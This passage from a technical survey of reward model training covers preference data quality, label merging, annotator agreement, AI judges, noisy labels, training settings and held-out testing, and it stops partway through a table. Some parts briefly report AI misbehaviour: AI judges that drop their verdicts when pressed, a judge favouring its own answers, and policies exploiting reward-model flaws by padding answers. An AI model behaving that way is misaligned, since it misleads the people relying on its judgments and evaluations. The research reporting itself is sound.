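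Vague prompts lower the quality of preference data before anyone labels it. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sorted 1,500 prompts by quality, sampled several answers to each from LLaMA3-8B, and scored the answers with a reward model. Better prompts raised the scores of both the best and the worst answers. In a larger experiment, they used GPT-4o to rewrite prompts that had led to low-scoring answers, then trained LLaMA3-8B with DPO on the resulting data. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated chat benchmark, was 18.8%, compared with 11.9% using the original prompts and 9.0% when low-scoring examples were filtered out instead. The rewrites changed the core task in about 12% of cases. Because the experiment tested policies rather than reward models, a similar gain for reward models is plausible but unproven.

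Preference data also depends on which models write the answers being compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from the team's own SFT models, which were close to what the policy would write. Wang and colleagues paired answers from two different models for each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17. *UltraFeedback* also used 17 models, including several sizes from the same family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. A varied pool covers more kinds of answers, but none of them come from the policy that a later team will train.

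### From several opinions to one label

InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers, rated each one from 1 to 7, and flagged problems such as invented facts. The team prioritized helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. As a result, the reward model learned somewhat different priorities from those used to judge the policy.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also mark neither answer as valid, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. They could search the internet but not use language models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and those who labeled science or code needed a relevant degree or work experience. Wang and colleagues then merged the labels:

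1. If anyone marked neither answer as valid, they discarded the pair.
2. They kept the three labels closest to one another.
3. If those three still differed by more than 2, they discarded the pair.
4. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Labels of 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, for example, could leave 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2. Labels of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33 and round to 0, so a two-to-one majority becomes a tie. The team released the ties but left them out of reward model training.

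After this cleaning, agreement was 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That number partly reflects the cleaning, since steps 2 and 3 remove disagreement by design. The vendor may also affect the labels. Labels from Scale AI's annotators clustered near −2 and 2, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual pairs, clustered near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained people to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. A team that uses preference strength as a margin should check for such differences first.

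Merging also hides minority views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups, and argues that disagreement often reflects ambiguity or differing values more than error.

### How agreement limits accuracy

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, and that sensitivity doesn't necessarily make people agree more.

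Agreement limits accuracy because no model can predict both sides of a disagreement. Suppose a share $p$ of labelers prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two random labelers then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

and a perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, matches a random label with probability $p$. If all pairs are equally hard, agreement of 72.6% implies that $p$ is 0.836, so the ceiling is about 84%. But the same agreement could come from a mixture in which labelers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. The ceiling would then be 72.6%.

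Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on four of five groups of labelers and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on these new labelers and 72.4% on labelers in the training groups. The model's accuracy could have been close to the highest that labeler disagreement allows or more than 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from average agreement alone. Collecting several labels per test pair would help, because they would show which pairs people disagree about.

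Merging several labels into one raises the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. If each labeler picks the more popular answer with probability $p = 0.836$ on every pair, a majority of three picks it 93% of the time. Discarding contested pairs raises the ceiling further, partly because it removes the hardest questions. So 75% accuracy on single labels may be a better result than 80% on merged and filtered labels.

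Individual annotators aren't fully consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and counted differences of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The typical annotator was routinely inconsistent by this measure.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that a fluent written justification is weak evidence of a considered choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were random, since the swap came afterwards and people could no longer see both answers.

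### Labels from AI judges

*UltraFeedback* was an early large-scale test of replacing human annotators with a language model. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of 63,967 prompts, rating instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness from 1 to 5. It received all four answers at once, along with a description of what each score meant, and had to explain its scores. This produced about 340,000 preference pairs, far more than the human-labeled datasets of the time.

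A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on these labels averaged 66.8% accuracy on four human-labeled test sets. Adding three human-labeled datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came on the three test sets that matched the added data, while accuracy on the fourth, WebGPT, rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model may have mostly learned the habits of particular groups of annotators from the human data.

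AI labels have their own errors. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Software bugs can also affect every label at once. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

AI judges are also easy to influence. Wu told 13 judges which answer they had picked and then pressed them to change it. The median judge did so in 91% of trials. If a pipeline shows a judge somebody else's verdict, the judge may simply repeat it.

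### Choosing which pairs to label

When labels are expensive, it matters which answers are paired for comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models. A small ensemble of networks predicted each answer's score and its uncertainty. A selection rule then chose two answers, an AI judge labeled them, and the team updated the ensemble before the next batch.

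One of their rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair that could plausibly have the largest quality gap. Suppose the best answer has a predicted score of 1.0 ± 0.2, and two weaker ones have −0.5 ± 1.0 and −0.8 ± 0.1. The largest plausible gap is 1.2 − (−1.5) = 2.7 with the first weak answer and 1.2 − (−0.9) = 2.1 with the second. The rule pairs the best answer with the first weak one because its quality is more uncertain. DRTS, a related rule, draws random scores from the estimated distributions and picks one answer with a high draw and another with a low draw.

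The table shows gains over the starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy column averages four benchmarks after DPO training.

| How the pair was chosen | Reward model gain on RewardBench 2 | Policy gain after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
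| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judge | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as significant. The dataset that always preferred the large Qwen model's answers over the small one's gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model. A likely reason is that a reward model can fit this dataset by learning to recognize the larger model's answers, which helps little in comparing two good answers from other models.

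Random pairs worked fairly well for reward models, which suggests that variety is important. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset, while DPO with the two new rules reached strong results with 5,000 to 10,000. The method reduces only the labeling, because it still generates 30 answers per prompt. All of the labels came from an AI judge, so the savings could be different with human annotators.

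### A pipeline that combines people and AI judges

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cleaned existing data instead of generating new answers. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the collection contained text written by language models, and over 95% was in English.

The first stage began with about 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. Language models described each pair's task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge it. Human annotators then checked pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run code to see whether it worked, but they made the final decision. These human-verified "gold" pairs were used for validation, while "silver" pairs labeled by AI judges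 were used for training.

The team then ran eight rounds of the following steps:

1. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver pairs and chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the gold pairs.
2. They looked for gold pairs that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from the unlabeled pool. A wrong prediction brought in up to eight new pairs. A correct one brought in $\lceil 8(1-p)\rceil$, where $p$ is the probability given to the human label, so a prediction at 69% brought in three and one at 90% brought in one.
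3. Several AI judges labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. The team sampled each judge repeatedly, in random answer order, and combined the votes.
4. They added the new AI labels to the silver set and any new human labels to the gold set.

This stage accumulated about a million pairs. The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions without human help. A pair kept its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, the AI judges decided its label. The team also trained a second reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then selected pairs whose label agreed with that model and with either the first reward model or the AI judges.

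In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels this filter kept and with 92% of its reversals. About one in seven of the kept labels may therefore be wrong or debatable. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

### Quality against quantity

Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline on an early version with 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the seed data and on all the data accumulated by the eighth round.

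| Training data | Seed | Round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels, no cleaning | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Training on another 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the seed model. But 290,000 cleaned pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

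In a separate test of one round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding the AI-written descriptions and guidelines increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models increased it to 3.2. The tools and instructions seem to have contributed more than unaided human judgment. These are small experiments on one pipeline, and the full eight rounds were too slow to repeat for each variant.

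Agreement with the gold labels followed a similar pattern. AI judges alone matched 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools. AI judges with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. The comparison somewhat favors the combined method, because the people who made the gold labels could also consult language models.

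Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. At that pace, they would have produced around 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of roughly $8,000 to $84,000. Some of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay. These figures exclude the AI judges and computing.

The final reward models are trained on the same 26 million pairs, except for one experimental version that adds the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The last column shows accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Random guessing would score 50%.

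| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| INF-ORM 70B (best earlier open model) | 73.8 | 54.0 |

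The 1.7B model beats the earlier 70B model on average, though not on RewardBench 2, where it scores 68.3 against 76.5. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters, their largest on this data, so it's unclear how much a far larger model would gain from it. They also didn't verify the reversed pairs, and can't yet explain why adding them helps so much. The ensemble of AI judges averaged 86.0, so the 8B Llama model roughly matches its teachers at a small fraction of the running cost.

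### What wrong labels do

Wu measured the effect of bad labels on two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some HH-RLHF training pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The typical gap between scores shrank much faster, halving with 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

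Smaller gaps aren't necessarily a sign of damage. Suppose labelers prefer an answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, the apparent preference is

$$0.88\times0.8+0.12\times0.2=0.73$$

and the gap falls to about 1, but the same answer still wins. The main practical effect is that a KL coefficient chosen for the old scores is now too strong.

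However, other results suggest real harm. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed its preference on 11% of comparisons. Wu also used the reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. The benefit shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The scores from the models trained on swapped labels still rose with the number of answers, so the problem was not visible in those scores.

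*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience to noisy labels. When half of the training labels were random, so that perhaps a quarter were wrong, accuracy on the original RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%. Accuracy fell least on safety questions, probably because the right answer is clearer.

Real errors aren't spread evenly, though. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noise in public datasets from both human and AI annotators, and notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Swapping every close pair is harsher than ordinary confusion, since confused annotators would still get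 about half of them right. The result still supports collecting extra labels for close pairs or leaving them out, as Liu and colleagues did when annotators couldn't decide.

### Length, formatting and answers nobody labeled

Labels can also favor unintended features, such as length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half were swapped. The two figures use different correlation measures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But labels that are half swapped carry no information about quality, so the preference for length probably came from the network itself. Removing length bias from the labels may therefore not remove it from the reward model.

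Formatting causes similar problems. In RewardBench's math questions, Wang and colleagues note, the correct answers appear in a box and the incorrect ones after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can pick the correct answer by recognizing the box. Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on formatting, though they describe these early experiments as under-studied. Other style preferences are deliberate. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether code had enough comments, so a policy trained on those labels may write more comments even for users who don't want them.

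A team can look for these biases by comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, and by testing the reward model on pairs with similar length and formatting. But annotation studies can't show how a policy will behave once it is trained on the reward model's score. A slight preference for length may do little harm among labeled answers of 200 to 400 words. During reinforcement learning, the policy could shift toward 2,000-word answers because they score even higher, and the dataset would contain no comparisons in which annotators rejected answers that long.

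## Controlled training experiments: base model, data mix, epochs and size

A team with clean preference data has to choose a starting checkpoint, a mix of datasets, a loss, a learning rate and a number of passes over the data. In controlled experiments, researchers vary these choices and score every reward model on the same test. In the largest open comparison, Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models while building RewardBench 2.

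### The 120-model study

All of the models used the Bradley–Terry loss and the same training code. Malik and colleagues varied four things:

- **Starting checkpoint:** Tulu 3 8B after each of its three training stages (SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, two untuned base models and two 70B models.
- **Data:** the Tulu set of 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, the Skywork set of 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets, or both.
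- **Epochs:** one, two or three full passes over the data.
- **Learning rate:** 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The experiments didn't cover every combination of settings. Most of the tuning runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the 70B models were trained only with the settings that had worked best at 8B. The table shows the best RewardBench 2 score for each checkpoint and dataset. Most questions on that test have one right answer among four, so guessing would score about 25.

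| Starting checkpoint | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | – | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
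| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Taking the best of several runs inflates every score, especially for the checkpoints with the most runs. Tulu 3 8B SFT had the most runs and still scored 4.6 points below Llama 8B Instruct, so that gap is probably real. Smaller gaps are less certain, because scores differed by about a point within each of two pairs of runs with the same listed settings (60.0 and 59.1, 72.9 and 71.9).

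### The starting checkpoint

Llama 8B Base, the Tulu 8B models and Llama 8B Instruct all come from the same pretrained network. Reward models trained from them on the same preference data score between 64.9 and 72.8. This 7.9-point spread is more than twice the gain from replacing Llama 8B Instruct with Llama 70B Instruct.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, also found that fine-tuning a model before reward training helps. They trained reward models from 40 chat models, the largest with about 10 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. In a separate test on the original RewardBench, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Base scored 72.9 and one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 84.2.

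The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether checkpoints trained beyond SFT are better starting points for a reward model. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiment, the score fell to 81.6 with the DPO checkpoint and 80.2 with the final one. In the 120-model study, the later Tulu checkpoints scored half a point higher than SFT when trained on both datasets, but 0.7 to 1.5 points lower when trained on either dataset alone. Ahrabian and colleagues used only about 7,000 pairs, so perhaps the later stages do a little harm that enough preference data can repair. The choice among these checkpoints matters much less than avoiding the base model.

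The best model family seems to depend on the data, so a team should try at least two families on its own data. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the best model in each size group beat the Llama 3 model by 3% to 14%, with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 consistently ahead. In the 120-model study, Llama 8B Instruct beat Qwen 7B Instruct by about 6 points on either dataset alone but lost by half a point on both together. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the same 26 million pairs, and Llama won by 6.5 points.

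Published benchmark results can narrow the list of candidate base models. Ahrabian and colleagues found that scores on many standard benchmarks correlate at 0.8 or more with reward model quality, but no single benchmark identified the very best candidates well. A formula combining model size with scores on two coding tests, a safety test and an instruction-following test identified more of the top five to ten.

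Some skills come almost entirely from the starting model. Trained on both datasets, the Qwen 7B Instruct reward model got 71.6% of the math questions right, compared with 61.7% for Llama 8B Instruct and 69.9% for Llama 70B Instruct. Its lead over the 70B model is only three questions out of 183, but that model is ten times its size. Qwen 7B Base scored 68.3%, so most of the advantage probably comes from pretraining.

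Being good at reasoning doesn't guarantee a good scalar reward model, however. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report from NVIDIA, compares 14B models trained on 82,000 pairs. Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 93.2 on RewardBench. Qwen3 scored 91.7 with its thinking mode off but 46.4 with it on, which is worse than guessing between two answers. A score that low after training suggests a mismatch between the data and the format the model expects, more than poor judgment. Teams should check which chat template their training code applies before ruling out the model.

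The base model also introduces a small bias. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its family slightly higher than reward models built on other bases did, whichever preference data they used. This bias matters most when a reward model compares answers from different models, for example to filter a dataset.

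### Mixing datasets

The two preference datasets had different strengths. Starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, training on the Skywork data gave higher scores for safety (88.0 against 81.1) and for spotting off-topic answers (93.7 against 71.3), while training on the Tulu data gave a higher score for factual accuracy (74.3 against 62.9). Training on both kept most of each advantage, scoring 89.8 for safety, 88.9 for spotting off-topic answers and 73.3 for factual accuracy.

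Malik and colleagues trained five 7B and 8B checkpoints on the Skywork and Tulu datasets, both separately and combined. For every checkpoint, the combination beat the better single dataset, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. Qwen gained the most, but more than half of its gain came from questions with several equally good answers, a category with only 102 prompts. The smaller Skywork set beat the Tulu set every time, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the results. It probably contributes, since subsampling either set lowered the scores.

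Combining the datasets can still lower accuracy in a particular domain. Llama 8B Instruct scored 66.7% on math with the Skywork data alone and 61.7% with both sets. A team that cares mainly about one kind of request should compare mixtures on that kind of request as well as on the overall average.

*Nemotron-Cascade* adds preference pairs meant to stop a reward model from simply favoring a stronger model's style. NVIDIA's team had a stronger model write the rejected answer from a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and a weaker model write the chosen answer. Asking the stronger model for subtly wrong answers didn't work. The team published no comparison with a reward model trained without these pairs, so we don't know how much the pairs helped.

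### Epochs and learning rate

The usual advice is to train for one epoch, because reward models overfit easily. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the network can always lower it by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. On a second pass, it can do this by memorizing the pairs. Mislabeled pairs make this worse, since they tend to get the largest gradient weights.

Malik and colleagues tested the advice directly:

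| Checkpoint, data and learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu SFT, Skywork data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen Instruct, Tulu data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch clearly helped in the first two rows and made little difference in the last two. At the highest learning rate, every extra epoch hurt performance. Two epochs at the lowest rate matched one at the middle rate, which suggests that one epoch at the lowest rate was too little training. A third epoch never beat the second. In the paper's wider set of results, eight of the 18 best models had trained for two epochs.

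Other teams report the opposite. *Command A* (2025), on Cohere's model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch, which Cohere attributes to memorization. Cohere instead trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then for one epoch on about 350,000 better ones. NVIDIA's team also tried longer training on its 82,000 pairs and got the best results from one epoch.

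The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. *Command A* reports a peak rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the rate at which extra epochs hurt in the 120-model study. The batch sizes may differ, though, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. NVIDIA used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the learning rate can't explain NVIDIA's result.

A team can choose the number of epochs with little extra work by testing the reward model on held-out pairs after each one. It should also measure the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses, because a second epoch may widen them, and the old KL coefficient would then be too weak.

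Batch size seems to matter less for quality. Liu and colleagues raised it from 256 pairs to 10,240, which cut compute by about 35% without changing final performance. But they had 26 million pairs. With 80,000, batches of 10,240 would allow only eight updates per epoch, compared with more than 300 for batches of 256.

### Comparing losses

Ratings and preferences usually come from different datasets, which makes it hard to compare regression with Bradley–Terry training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer on five attributes and marked which answer in each pair was slightly better, better or much better. After cleaning, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

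The two kinds of label overlap but aren't interchangeable. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

Besides the plain and margin losses, Wang and colleagues tried a scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference $m$, from 1 to 3:

$$\mathcal{L}=-m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

If one answer is much better ($m=3$) and the current score gap is 0.8, the gradient weight is 0.93 with the scaled loss and 0.90 with the margin loss. Once the gap reaches 3, the weight falls to 0.14 with the scaled loss but only to 0.50 with the margin loss. The scaled loss therefore gives strong preferences more influence without requiring a very wide gap.

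They trained every version from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested it on the original RewardBench.

| Training | From the instruct model | After helpfulness regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

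Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between regression and Bradley–Terry matters little as long as the loss uses preference strength. The best result came from regression followed by the scaled loss. Moving the weights further in the direction of the second stage raised the score to 94.1, which led the leaderboard in October 2024. But the results in the second column also draw on two sets of labels, so the order of losses isn't the only difference. The scores span only 2.2 points and come from one base model and one dataset.

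They also trained a model to write out a comparison by imitating the annotators' explanations. It scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 when trained to give only the verdict. Generative reward models have since improved. Liu and colleagues list a score of 92.9 for a 32B model from *RM-R1* (2025), which trains its judges to reason.

In theory, regression and Bradley–Terry training should work well together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also limits the error in pairwise preferences. For example, if each score is within 0.2 of its true value, the gap between two scores is off by at most 0.4 and the predicted probability by at most 0.1. This assumes that the ratings measure the same quality as the preferences, which seems only partly true given the 45.5% figure.

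More elaborate losses have a weaker record. Liu and colleagues compared reward models derived from Gemma 2 27B and found that no version with an altered loss beat the plain one on average across seven benchmarks. The plain model averaged 71.2, and two variants averaged 71.0 and 65.0. Both variants scored higher than the plain model on the original RewardBench, so a team using only that test would have picked one of them. Liu and colleagues caution that the finding covers only this model series. The comparison also uses finished models from different teams, which may differ in more than the loss.

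### How large the reward model should be

Larger reward models usually score higher when the data and model family are the same. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports RewardBench scores of 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 for Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Style influenced the smaller models more. A 72B model that had already trained on 15 million preference pairs learned faster at first but finished at 94.1, slightly below the 72B model without that earlier training.

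In *RM-R1*, generative reward models also improved steadily from 7B to 32B, but some smaller scalar models from InternLM2 and Skywork beat larger ones. The Skywork models differ in family as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Better data can also outweigh a large difference in size, as it did for the 1.7B model that beat a 70B one in the annotation studies.

The main argument for using a small reward model is that it takes less compute to train. Malik and colleagues needed 64 H100 GPU hours per epoch for an 8B reward model and 1,280 for each 70B one. With the GPU hours used for one 70B model, a team could train ten 8B models for two epochs each, and so test several checkpoints and learning rates.

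It is much less clear how large a reward model should be relative to the policy. InstructGPT used a 6B reward model to train a 175B policy, while NVIDIA's team used a 72B reward model to train 8B and 14B policies. NVIDIA's team found larger reward models more reliable on answers unlike those in the preference data. When the same 7B policy was trained with reward models from 7B to 72B, the smallest reward model led the policy to pad its answers. This is evidence for a larger reward model, but it comes from one pipeline with no KL penalty, which leaves the policy freer to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

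*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, with a fixed generative judge and policies from 0.6B to 8B. A stronger reference judge scored the results. Larger policies ended up with better scores when the training judge gave only a verdict. When it reasoned first, the 8B policy reached the highest peak, but its score began to fall around step 130. The 4B policy began to decline around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment doesn't establish why they declined. A reward model and stopping point that worked for a smaller policy may therefore not work for a larger one.

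### Full fine-tuning or adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product supplies the change:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This greatly reduces the memory the optimizer needs.

Controlled comparisons of full fine-tuning and LoRA on reward models are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from related tasks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 72 matched comparisons in supervised fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all of them, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. LoRA's best learning rate was about 33 times higher.

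*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) studies a language model with a classification head that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, which is closer to a scalar reward model. With 4,000 training examples, LoRA scored 73.0% and full fine-tuning 73.7%. With the full training set, LoRA scored 78.0% and full fine-tuning 80.8%. If reward models behave the same way, LoRA will score slightly below full fine-tuning on small datasets and further below it on large ones.

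Some teams train reward models with adapters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes one trained at rank 256 for two epochs. The researchers expected a rank that high to behave like full fine-tuning because earlier work found that fine-tuning changes are approximately low-rank. They didn't test whether it did.

### Settings to start from

These settings are for a scalar reward model of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters.

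| Choice | Starting point | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | An SFT or instruct model, from at least two families | Firm that earlier fine-tuning helps; no family wins consistently |
| Data | All of the clean datasets that cover different skills | Good: five small checkpoints, but one study and one benchmark |
| Loss | Plain Bradley–Terry, or the scaled version if labels include strength | Plain is a safe default; the scaled loss rests on one small dataset |
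| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning | Good: three teams settled in this range |
| Epochs | One, then test a second | Mixed: results conflict |
| Batch size | 64 to 256 for datasets under a few hundred thousand pairs | Common practice, with little direct testing |
| Method | LoRA for trial runs, full fine-tuning for the final model | Indirect: evidence from other tasks |
| Size | At least the policy's size, if affordable | Weak: few experiments vary the ratio |

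Based on the 33-fold ratio, the learning rate search for LoRA could start near 1 × 10⁻⁴. The choice of checkpoint also needs rechecking before reinforcement learning, because in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, reward models from the policy's own lineage worked better than some that scored higher on the benchmark.

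## Benchmark tests: checking a reward model on held-out comparisons

A reward model can rank its training pairs correctly by memorizing them, so a team needs to test it on comparisons left out of training. Pairs held out from the team's own labeled data make the most relevant test, because they contain the kinds of prompts the team cares about. Public benchmarks show how a model compares with others, and they are quick to run. According to Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for an 8B reward model and 30 minutes for a 70B one.

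### Building a held-out set

The team should split its data by prompt, not by pair. A ranking of four answers to one prompt produces six pairs. If five of them go into the training set and the sixth into the test set, the reward model will already have been trained on both test answers, and its test accuracy will be misleadingly high.

Near-copies cause the same problem. Before training Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues searched for pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the matches were false alarms, and they removed the rest. They later searched for runs as short as five words, in answers as well as prompts, and found no further contamination.

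The size of the set determines which differences are meaningful. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a test of this size can't reliably separate reward models that score 75% and 76%. A reward model tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together, so 1,000 pairs from 200 prompts are less informative than 1,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts. If the team uses the set to choose a checkpoint, it needs another set for the final figure, because the best of several noisy scores is usually slightly too high. Some of the answers should also come from the policy that the team plans to train, since the reward model will have to score that policy's answers.

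### Accuracy by strength of preference

A single accuracy figure can hide serious mistakes. Suppose annotators marked how much better the chosen answer was in each of 1,000 pairs, and two reward models performed as follows:

| Strength of preference | Pairs | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 600 | 67% | 76% |
| Better | 300 | 85% | 75% |
| Much better | 100 | 93% | 69% |
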